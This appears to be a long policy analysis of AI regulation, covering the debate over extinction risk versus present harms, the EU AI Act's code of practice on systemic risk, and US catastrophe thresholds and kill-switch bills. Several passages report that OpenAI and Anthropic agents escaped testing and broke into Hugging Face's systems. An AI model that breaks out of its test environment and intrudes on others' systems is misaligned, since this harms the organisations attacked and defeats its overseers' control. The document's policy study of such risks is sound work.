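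Crowding out could still happen inside a particular institution, and rights groups see a possible case in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. To test this, a parliament needs to know how many inspectors worked on discrimination, how many hours of hearings it got and how long complaints took, both before and after the new risk joined the agenda. The AI Office's count of 38 safety staff, for example, doesn't show on its own whether they came from other duties or whether the Commission would never have hired them without the fear of catastrophe.

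### Who gains from talk of extinction

Many critics who make the distraction claim also accuse AI companies of talking about extinction because it is profitable. The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) collected early versions of this accusation. The linguist Emily Bender said that such warnings make a product seem more powerful and so amount to free advertising. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems that regulation needed to solve.

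The accusation now comes from the right as well as the left. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, an October 2026 article in The Nation, argues that attention should go to military AI that obeys its users, such as the targeting software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. It also quotes David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". He meant that the company wants rules only large firms can afford to follow.

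Whittaker thinks the fear helps companies escape regulation, and Sacks thinks it helps them get it passed. Both can be right only if the companies want rules strict enough to hurt small rivals but too narrow to cover their own current products. That is possible, and one can check by comparing the bills a company supports with those it lobbies against.

AlgorithmWatch has made the most developed case that attention to one AI risk takes it from others. Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In this account, AI executives draw attention to a larger danger that only they claim to understand, which works better than disputing the evidence about discrimination or deepfakes. Kayser-Bril thinks Elon Musk had used the same tactic before, when he promoted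 the hyperloop, a train in a tube that existed only in theory, to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California.

For Europe, Kayser-Bril points to a September 2023 speech in which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules of American AI companies. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. These events fit the accusation but do not establish it. The EU still adopted the Act in 2024, and when the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems, the reason it gave was unfinished technical standards, not extinction.

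The comparison with other industries also supports two readings of AI executives' warnings. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. If no industry has ever gained by exaggerating how deadly its product is, AI executives may have invented a strategy, or they may believe what they say.

Alexander argues that they believe it. He first points out that people without a stake in the companies share the fear, including Bengio, Hinton and many of the mostly academic researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Alexander says neither Bengio nor Hinton was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak freely. Several people gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

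Alexander also argues that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a 62-page debate on strategy dated October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he warned in a podcast that competing developers might neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. When he called for a slowdown in September 2026, he had therefore been worried about this for at least nine years.

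This evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products, but a sincere belief can still be profitable, and a company can choose when to express it and which remedies to recommend. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so that journalists treat its staff as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". That could be true even if every employee were honest. The article also notes that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling a chatbot, gave such warnings years ago.

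The warnings have worked poorly as a plan for avoiding regulation. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who distrusts the company heads, blames their predictions for much of the public backlash against data centres. Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines* reports that American lawmakers proposed a compulsory off switch in July 2026, within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in.

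### Who gains from talk of present harms

Companies can also use present harms to argue against rules on distant ones. Before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then in charge of global affairs at Meta, said that time spent on something "out there" leaves less for what is in front of people, DailyAI reported. He wanted the summit to focus on the danger AI-generated content poses to elections. He made the same point about "a tomorrow which hasn't arrived yet" at an event that year, according to Concordia's summary, *A Conversation with Sir Nick Clegg, President of Global Affairs of Meta*.

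This is the distraction claim almost word for word, from an executive of one of the world's largest technology companies. Clegg warned against premature calls for regulation rather than urging tough action, and compared fears about AI to a "moral panic" over video games and bicycles, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. Meta also released its models for anyone to download, a practice that rules against catastrophic misuse might have restricted.

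So Meta had as clear an interest in playing down the risk of extinction as its rivals may have had in playing it up. Some firms do a little of both. In July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive was among those calling for caution about AI, according to the Hindustan Times, and Microsoft then joined Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies in a letter warning that regulation should not "drive innovation overseas". If legislators dismissed every argument that suited some company, they would have to dismiss all the arguments on both sides.

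### A speaker's motive and the truth of the claim

Clegg was right that AI could be used to mislead voters, whatever Meta stood to gain by his saying so. Similarly, the agents did break into Hugging Face's systems, whatever OpenAI's reasons for describing the incident as it did. John Thickstun, a researcher at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's account was mainly public relations, meant to suggest that its technology was powerful and worthy of investment, and he may be right about that motive.

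Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* complains that arguments about corporate conspiracies have replaced careful study of the risk. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they doubt that AI agents act of their own will. They still conclude that such software can do terrible damage and that governments should look closely at how this could happen. People can evidently reach that view without trusting the companies or accepting forecasts of catastrophe.

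The distraction claim has a similar gap. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for "serious discussion about actual risks" in place of talk about extinction. The word "actual" assumes that extinction is not a real risk, which is the main question in dispute. Time spent on extinction is wasted if its chance is practically zero, even if no other subject loses attention, but well spent if the chance is 5%, even if some of that time comes from other work. The 2023 review eventually concludes that the dispute about distraction is not worth having, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That goes slightly too far, since a government that takes both dangers seriously still needs to know whether its new safety team is taking staff from its discrimination team.

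Motive matters when a government has to rely on a claim it can't check. Nobody outside a company can fully check its forecast of what its next model will do. Officials should therefore discount a forecast that would bring the company money or legal privileges, and look for people with other interests who have seen the same evidence. They can also judge each proposal by whom it would benefit. In Amodei's plan for slowing down, the outside evaluators could embarrass Anthropic, but the antitrust waiver would let the leading companies agree on how fast to compete. A legislator could accept the evaluators at once and refuse the waiver until someone other than the companies had made the case for it.

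## Deciding which risks a law must cover: the European Union

Once legislators have settled on priorities, they still have to write them into rules that companies and courts can apply. In the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, they graded uses of AI by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and gave separate duties to the makers of the most capable models. In 2025, the experts working out the details of those duties clashed with rights groups over whether the duties should cover discrimination.

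### Uses and models

The first ordering ranks uses of AI. The Act bans a few outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses come next and include screening job applicants, assessing asylum claims and keeping a medical device safe. Companies may sell these systems if they manage the risks, use suitable data and keep records. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes almost no duties on most other software.

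The second ordering concerns what a model can do, whatever people use it for. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its maker must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others, for instance because they have many users.

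A product's place in one ordering does not determine its place in the other. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) points out that a product can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the high-risk rules. A language tutor built on a frontier model could be an example. Conversely, a simple program that decides who gets welfare benefits can be high-risk without using a frontier model.

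### What makes a risk "systemic"

The dispute was about the two main parts of the definition in Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on interests that include fundamental rights.

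The first part suits catastrophists because it picks out dangers that grow with a model's abilities. The second part names fundamental rights. Suppose thousands of employers use a new frontier model that ranks job applicants with foreign names lower, just as older and weaker models did. Many people's rights are at stake, but it is unclear whether the risk is "specific" to the new model's capabilities.

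Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including weapons and loss of control, but also harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. Recitals introduce an EU law and help courts to interpret its articles, but do not create duties themselves. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, write that legislators intentionally took this recital almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Caroli is well placed to know, having helped to write the Act as a European Parliament staffer. The recital is good evidence that legislators thought a risk to rights could be systemic, but the words "specific to" in the article still apply.

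### The first two drafts of the code

The Act left the details to a code of practice. Companies may sign the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and close to 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald chaired the one on risk assessment.

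The dispute began with the first draft. Hugging Face warned in its *EU AI Act* comments that the work required on some of the listed categories would probably leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. It also doubted that companies could deal with such risks by examining a model without considering how people use it. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face's systems. This provided recent evidence for one of the more speculative dangers, but the point about resources still holds.

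Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories had to treat five risks as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. They only had to consider others, including privacy, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent.

The drafters also explained how they chose the five risks. Besides the legal definition, they considered whether harm could spread quickly, set off further harm, be impossible to reverse or be caused by a small number of people. These criteria resemble the case for putting catastrophic risks first, though discrimination can also spread when many products rely on one biased model. The drafters also asked whether international documents recognised the risk and whether a model's maker could assess it. Discrimination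 made the list only where it came from the model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse.

### Why the third draft cut the list to four

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March of that year, changed the task from identifying systemic risks to "selecting" those significant enough for further work. Only four were compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
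- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination went on a list of risks for possible selection, along with privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images. Critics called this the optional list. Companies still had to consider the foreseeable risks on it, but they had to assess a risk further only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

The change also affected what companies had to do about a risk after selecting it. For each compulsory risk, a company had to define levels of danger in advance, including one it would not accept. For example, it might decide how much help with a pathogen a model could give before the company withheld the model. For all other risks, defining these levels became optional, so a company did not have to say what level of discrimination it would consider unacceptable.

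The drafters' main reason was the wording of the Act. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that the "core component" of the definition was that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. On this reading, bias that ordinary models also show is a matter for other laws, however serious it is.

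They also thought rights risks were better suited to other rules, including the Act's own rules for AI systems, the GDPR and the EU's laws on digital services and markets. This approach has practical appeal because the maker of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer will use it to rank job applicants or suggest recipes, whereas an employer knows what its software is for. A short list of risks also lets a few specialists examine each one more thoroughly.

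### The objections

Three texts from March 2025 set out the case against the draft: CDT's analysis, the article by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, and a joint letter to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, published as CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*. They are not independent, because Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European branch, which signed the letter, and Harris signed it too. But the signatories also included Pour Demain, which wants more staff to supervise general-purpose models, so concern about the list went beyond traditional rights groups.

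Their legal argument was that a model's reach can make a risk systemic, even if the risk does not come from the model's newest abilities. The Act's lead negotiators had made a similar argument in a letter. This is a weak reading of the sentence, because reach is one way for a risk to have a significant impact, and the risk must still be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The argument is stronger as an account of what legislators wanted, given Recital 110 and the negotiators' letter. A court would probably give more weight to the article's wording than to what negotiators wrote after adopting it.

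CDT made a better argument by accepting the drafters' test. It cited research that found larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If prejudice grows with capability, some discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk even on the narrow reading. The research doesn't show that every kind of bias grows with scale, but it is a good reason for companies to test for it.

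CDT also examined the other laws and found gaps:

- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that makes a model may not run one.
- Data protection authorities decide case by case whether the GDPR applies to a model at all.
- The Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of risks to rights.

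The gaps matter most for a small company that builds hiring software on someone else's model and inherits its bias. Under the third draft, the model's maker had to record how it had looked for bias but did not have to tell the small company. Outside assessors might also have missed the bias, because they had to examine only the risks the maker had identified.

In the joint letter, CDT and the other signatories also responded to the defence that the code should build on safety frameworks many companies already used. They said all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A law that copies companies' existing practices will also omit the risks they chose to leave out.

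### What the final code requires

The final text of July 2025 was a compromise. It kept the four compulsory risks and did not restore discrimination to the list, but companies could no longer choose which rights risks to consider.

| Version | Risks that are always systemic | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | The four below, in slightly different words, and illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
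| Third draft, March 2025 | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | On a list for possible selection |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must examine it and decide whether it is systemic |

Under the European Commission's final chapter, a company that signs must do the following about rights before it puts a model on the market:

1. List the risks to fundamental rights that the model could create and that could be systemic. It must draw on examples such as discrimination, privacy, free expression and sexual images made without consent, and on what it knows about past incidents.
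2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk, including any discriminatory bias in the model.
3. Decide which of these risks are systemic. For those that are, it must imagine how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity.
4. Decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. If one is not, the company must reduce it or hold the model back.
5. Describe the whole process in a report to the AI Office.

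The third step still allows a company to stop early. The code makes it "essential" that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, but treats growing with a model's reach as only a "contributing" characteristic. The drafters therefore kept their reading of the Act. A company whose model gives lower scores to people with foreign names could write that older models do the same, conclude that the risk is not systemic, and stop there.

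But the company would have to explain how it had looked for such risks, and the AI Office could disagree. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and ALLAI, in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), both read the code as requiring companies to look beyond the four risks. This improves on the third draft, but outsiders may struggle to see how much it achieves, because companies have to publish summaries of their reports only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

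Rights risks also get looser treatment once a company accepts that they are systemic. For the four compulsory risks, the company must set measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, but for other risks it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This is sensible for privacy, which is hard to express as a level of ability, but it makes companies' decisions harder to compare.

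### The reported plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and the first big test concerns loss of control. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Both companies have signed the code. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that they replied on 24 November.

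The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

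Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told the press the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Under this approach, the rules would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but regulators could step in only after a model had escaped.

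The Act could also be read more broadly, because Article 55 makes companies responsible for systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission brings a case on that basis and wins, the Act will cover much more of the work done inside laboratories. Catastrophists would benefit most, but supporters of the near-term approach could also welcome the case, because the agents attacked real organisations.

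### The delay for high-risk uses

The rules for hiring software and similar systems were due to start on the same day as the Commission's powers over model makers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them by 16 months. Like the Commission's proposal, they left the rules for general-purpose models alone, and the existing bans stayed in force too, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. The calendar is now as follows:

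| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over makers of general-purpose models, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, benefits and asylum |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
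| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission had proposed letting the rules start earlier if standards and guidance were ready, with 2027 and 2028 as the latest start dates. The final law has fixed dates, so applicants for jobs and benefits will have to wait for the rules' protections even if the standards arrive early. The fundamental rights impact assessments are also delayed.

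Older systems get even more time. The high-risk rules will never apply to hiring software that goes on sale in November 2027 unless its design changes significantly. A benefits office with an older system has until August 2030 to comply. A government could therefore install software like the Dutch tax office's today and run it for more than three years before these rules applied, although data protection and discrimination law would apply throughout.

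### Which approach the calendar favours

The timing of the EU's rules for companies that make AI models suits people who put catastrophic risks first. The duties are in force, one regulator supervises a small number of companies, and three of the four risks that companies must cover are ones that catastrophists stress most. The AI Office's October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same order of priority.

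Lawmakers have also given near-term harms higher priority when they were visible enough. The ban on sexual deepfakes became law about six months after the Grok scandal, in the same amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. It covers tools made to produce them and general image generators whose makers foresee such abuse and lack adequate safeguards. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for a model maker that fails to manage systemic risks such as the escape of an AI agent.

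The delay to the high-risk rules has hurt the fundamental-rights approach most. Its supporters won some bans that already apply, but the delayed rules were meant to protect people from less visible decisions about jobs, benefits and asylum. Such decisions rarely cause a scandal until many people have suffered, as in the Netherlands.

This order mainly reflects which rules were ready first, so it does not prove that the Commission cares less about rights. Experts could write a code for about a dozen companies in nine months, while standards for high-risk systems have to work for employers, hospitals and police forces. Still, the delay affects a rejected job applicant in much the same way whatever its cause.

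Staffing could change the order of priorities again. The European Union's amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI built into very large platforms. The same office will therefore have to deal with both escaped agents and Grok's images. In 2025 the code's chairs backed a call for the office to have 100 people in its safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. In July 2026 it had 38 safety staff and 145 staff in total. The amendments promise "adequate resources" but don't say how many staff that means.

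If a national regulator has good reason to suspect that such a product breaks the Act, it can ask the office to take action. The office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. A regulator worried about a biased chatbot could use this to find out whether the office has decided that the risk is small or has nobody free to investigate it.

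## Setting thresholds for catastrophic harm: the United States

American legislators have mostly set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. Recent state laws and several federal proposals define a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The EU's code instead gives companies a list of risks they must consider.

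Congress has passed very little legislation on AI itself. By the summer of 2026, the only AI law passed in its current two-year session made it a crime to share deepfakes and "revenge porn", according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. States therefore legislated first, and members of Congress have copied much of their wording.

### How the states arrived at 50 people

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a "critical harm". According to Inside Global Tech, that meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The harm had to come from certain causes, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, though a final category covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

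Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he objected that it did not take into account whether the AI was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The EU grades uses for a similar reason, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't distinguish between uses either. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in what companies have to do. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, but the law doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model.

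The threshold also fell during drafting, from 100 people in a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly to 50 in the Assembly's September analysis. New York's RAISE Act set the figure at 100 or more people when legislators first passed it in June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor signed the act that December, and in March 2026 she signed negotiated amendments that brought its definition into line with California's. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

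The definitions now compare as follows:

| Law or proposal | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Causes that count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, crimes by a model, comparable grave harms | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; escape from control | In force |
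| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same as SB 53 | In force from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress), July 2026 text | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Nearly the same, plus help with cyber weapons | Under revision |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Private draft |

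The details come from AGORA's unofficial copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *S. 8828* and the *FRONTIER Act* exclude falls in share value. Without that exclusion, a drop in share prices after an AI accident could exceed the $1 billion threshold by itself.

These thresholds are low by the standards of research on catastrophe. The experts in MIT's Delphi study used a scale on which 51 deaths would be "substantial", two levels below "catastrophic", and a loss of $1 billion would be "severe", one level below. A government could support these laws without believing that AI might destroy civilisation, since a disaster the size of an airliner crash would meet the threshold.

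### Who could stop a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, goes beyond the state laws by letting the commerce secretary order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model. The secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July text defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This adds a timing requirement to the definition in the table but no minimum probability, so much would depend on the secretary's judgment.

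The July text does limit how long the secretary's orders last. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. A company that defies an order risks a penalty of $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully risk up to ten years in prison. Judicial review is the weak point because, apart from constitutional claims, a company could not go to court until the secretary had issued a final order, and the hearing before then would take place inside the secretary's own department. The secretary could therefore close a laboratory for weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

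Under the same text's expected-value test, outside assessors of the very largest developers would check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a small chance of killing thousands could pass if it was expected to lead to enough new medicines. Whoever drafts the detailed rules would have to decide how to compare such benefits and harms.

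Anthropic's draft would give the government a narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from one of the three causes in the table, so help with a nerve agent would apparently not count. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

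Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises the draft as lax, partly because AI companies could pay the evaluators who examine them. A foreseeable risk would be enough to halt a model, although the headline could be read as requiring 50 deaths first. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading companies have disclosed comes near either threshold. In practice, the government would therefore have to rely on forecasts.

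### The December proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had three stricter proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
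- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it.

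The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could matter as much to supporters of the near-term approach as to those who put catastrophic risks first. Hashim and colleagues describe a rule that depends on what a model did and to whom, so a company could sue if an escaped agent damaged its systems, even if nobody died. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. That would be too late if Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year.

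Schiff's stated concerns go beyond the usual thresholds. In October he said that oversight should cover catastrophic misuse, attacks on the financial system and threats to personal privacy, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

Democrats wrote most of these proposals and will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so any of the three proposals needs either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

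### What falls below the line

Suppose a state agency uses AI to decide who gets a benefit, and it wrongly refuses $5,000 to each of 100,000 people. They lose $500 million in total, and nobody dies. This is half the dollar threshold in SB 53, so the risk of such a loss does not count as catastrophic under the law.

Lowering the threshold would not bring such harms under the law. If the agency refused 300,000 people, the loss would be $1.5 billion, but the software would not have helped to make a weapon, committed a crime unsupervised or escaped from anyone's control. A court might also treat the refusals as 300,000 separate decisions rather than a "single incident". And the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far more than a program that sorts benefit claims needs. The Dutch tax office's algorithm would have fallen outside the law for all of these reasons,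 so the list of causes does more than the dollar figure to exclude such harms.

The threshold also leaves out harm that builds up one person at a time. If 60 teenagers killed themselves after conversations with the same chatbot, the total would exceed the threshold, but each death would be a separate incident. Grok's sexualised images hurt very many people without physically injuring them or destroying their property.

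The rules can also miss events that catastrophists care about. SB 53 requires a company to report losing control of a model only if someone died or was injured, so OpenAI probably had no duty under that clause to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The July text of the FRONTIER Act closes this gap by covering any loss of control.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would cover only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might therefore not cover the break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

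### Why legislators keep these laws narrow

Defenders of the threshold say that other laws already deal with wrongful refusals and deepfakes. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a program made the decision. Under New York's RAISE Act, the new duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights. A narrow law on catastrophe therefore takes nothing away from someone wrongly refused benefits.

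They can also argue that narrow laws are easier to pass, and the history of one federal proposal supports this. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, covering everything from frontier models to school lessons. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A law that tried to cover every AI harm at once would have to get past even more committees and lobbyists.

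California is weaker evidence for the same point. SB 1047 was also about catastrophe, and Newsom vetoed it, so SB 53 probably became law more because its duties were lighter than because of its subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

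Critics reply that a narrow law reflects a choice about whose injuries count. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe instead of more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a broader approach in a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing. Its definition of "adverse AI incidents" includes serious erosion of civil liberties as well as loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill has not passed, so it does not show that a definition this broad could be enacted.

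The critics' better argument is that the defence relies on other laws that can be hard to use. A rejected applicant can use civil rights law only after finding out that software was involved and getting some evidence of how it worked. States have begun to pass laws to provide that information, but those laws have had powerful opponents.

### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado passed the best known of these laws in 2024. It set no minimum number of victims. Companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those using it also had to assess its effects, tell people about it and let them appeal decisions that went against them.

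The law never took effect in that form. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

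A notice still helps, because people who know that a program rejected them can ask a lawyer. But it leaves victims to find the discrimination, whereas the old law put much of that work on the companies.

Other states have since gone further. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has a law on watermarks for AI-generated content.

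### Pre-emption as a choice of priorities

Pre-emption is the overriding of state law by federal law. People may be better protected if Congress replaces a type of state law with a strong federal rule, but if it replaces the law with nothing, it has given the risk that law addressed a lower priority without having to say so. Assessing each proposal therefore requires knowing which state laws it would override and what would replace them.

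The June draft would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports. Saxena gives examples from Trahan's office of what that meant:

| State laws | Under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Federal rules would take their place |
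| California's law on summaries of training data | Overridden |
| California's law on watermarks | Partly overridden |
| Rules on how people and companies use AI | Left in place |
| General privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws | Left in place |

The draft offered substantial federal safeguards against catastrophic risk in return for preempting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says the largest developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million a day, both tougher than California's rules. The exchange was worse for discrimination. A state could still have punished an employer for using biased hiring software, but could not have required the maker of the underlying model to test it for bias, which small employers cannot easily do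 themselves.

Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, said any attempt to limit states' power to protect working people was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

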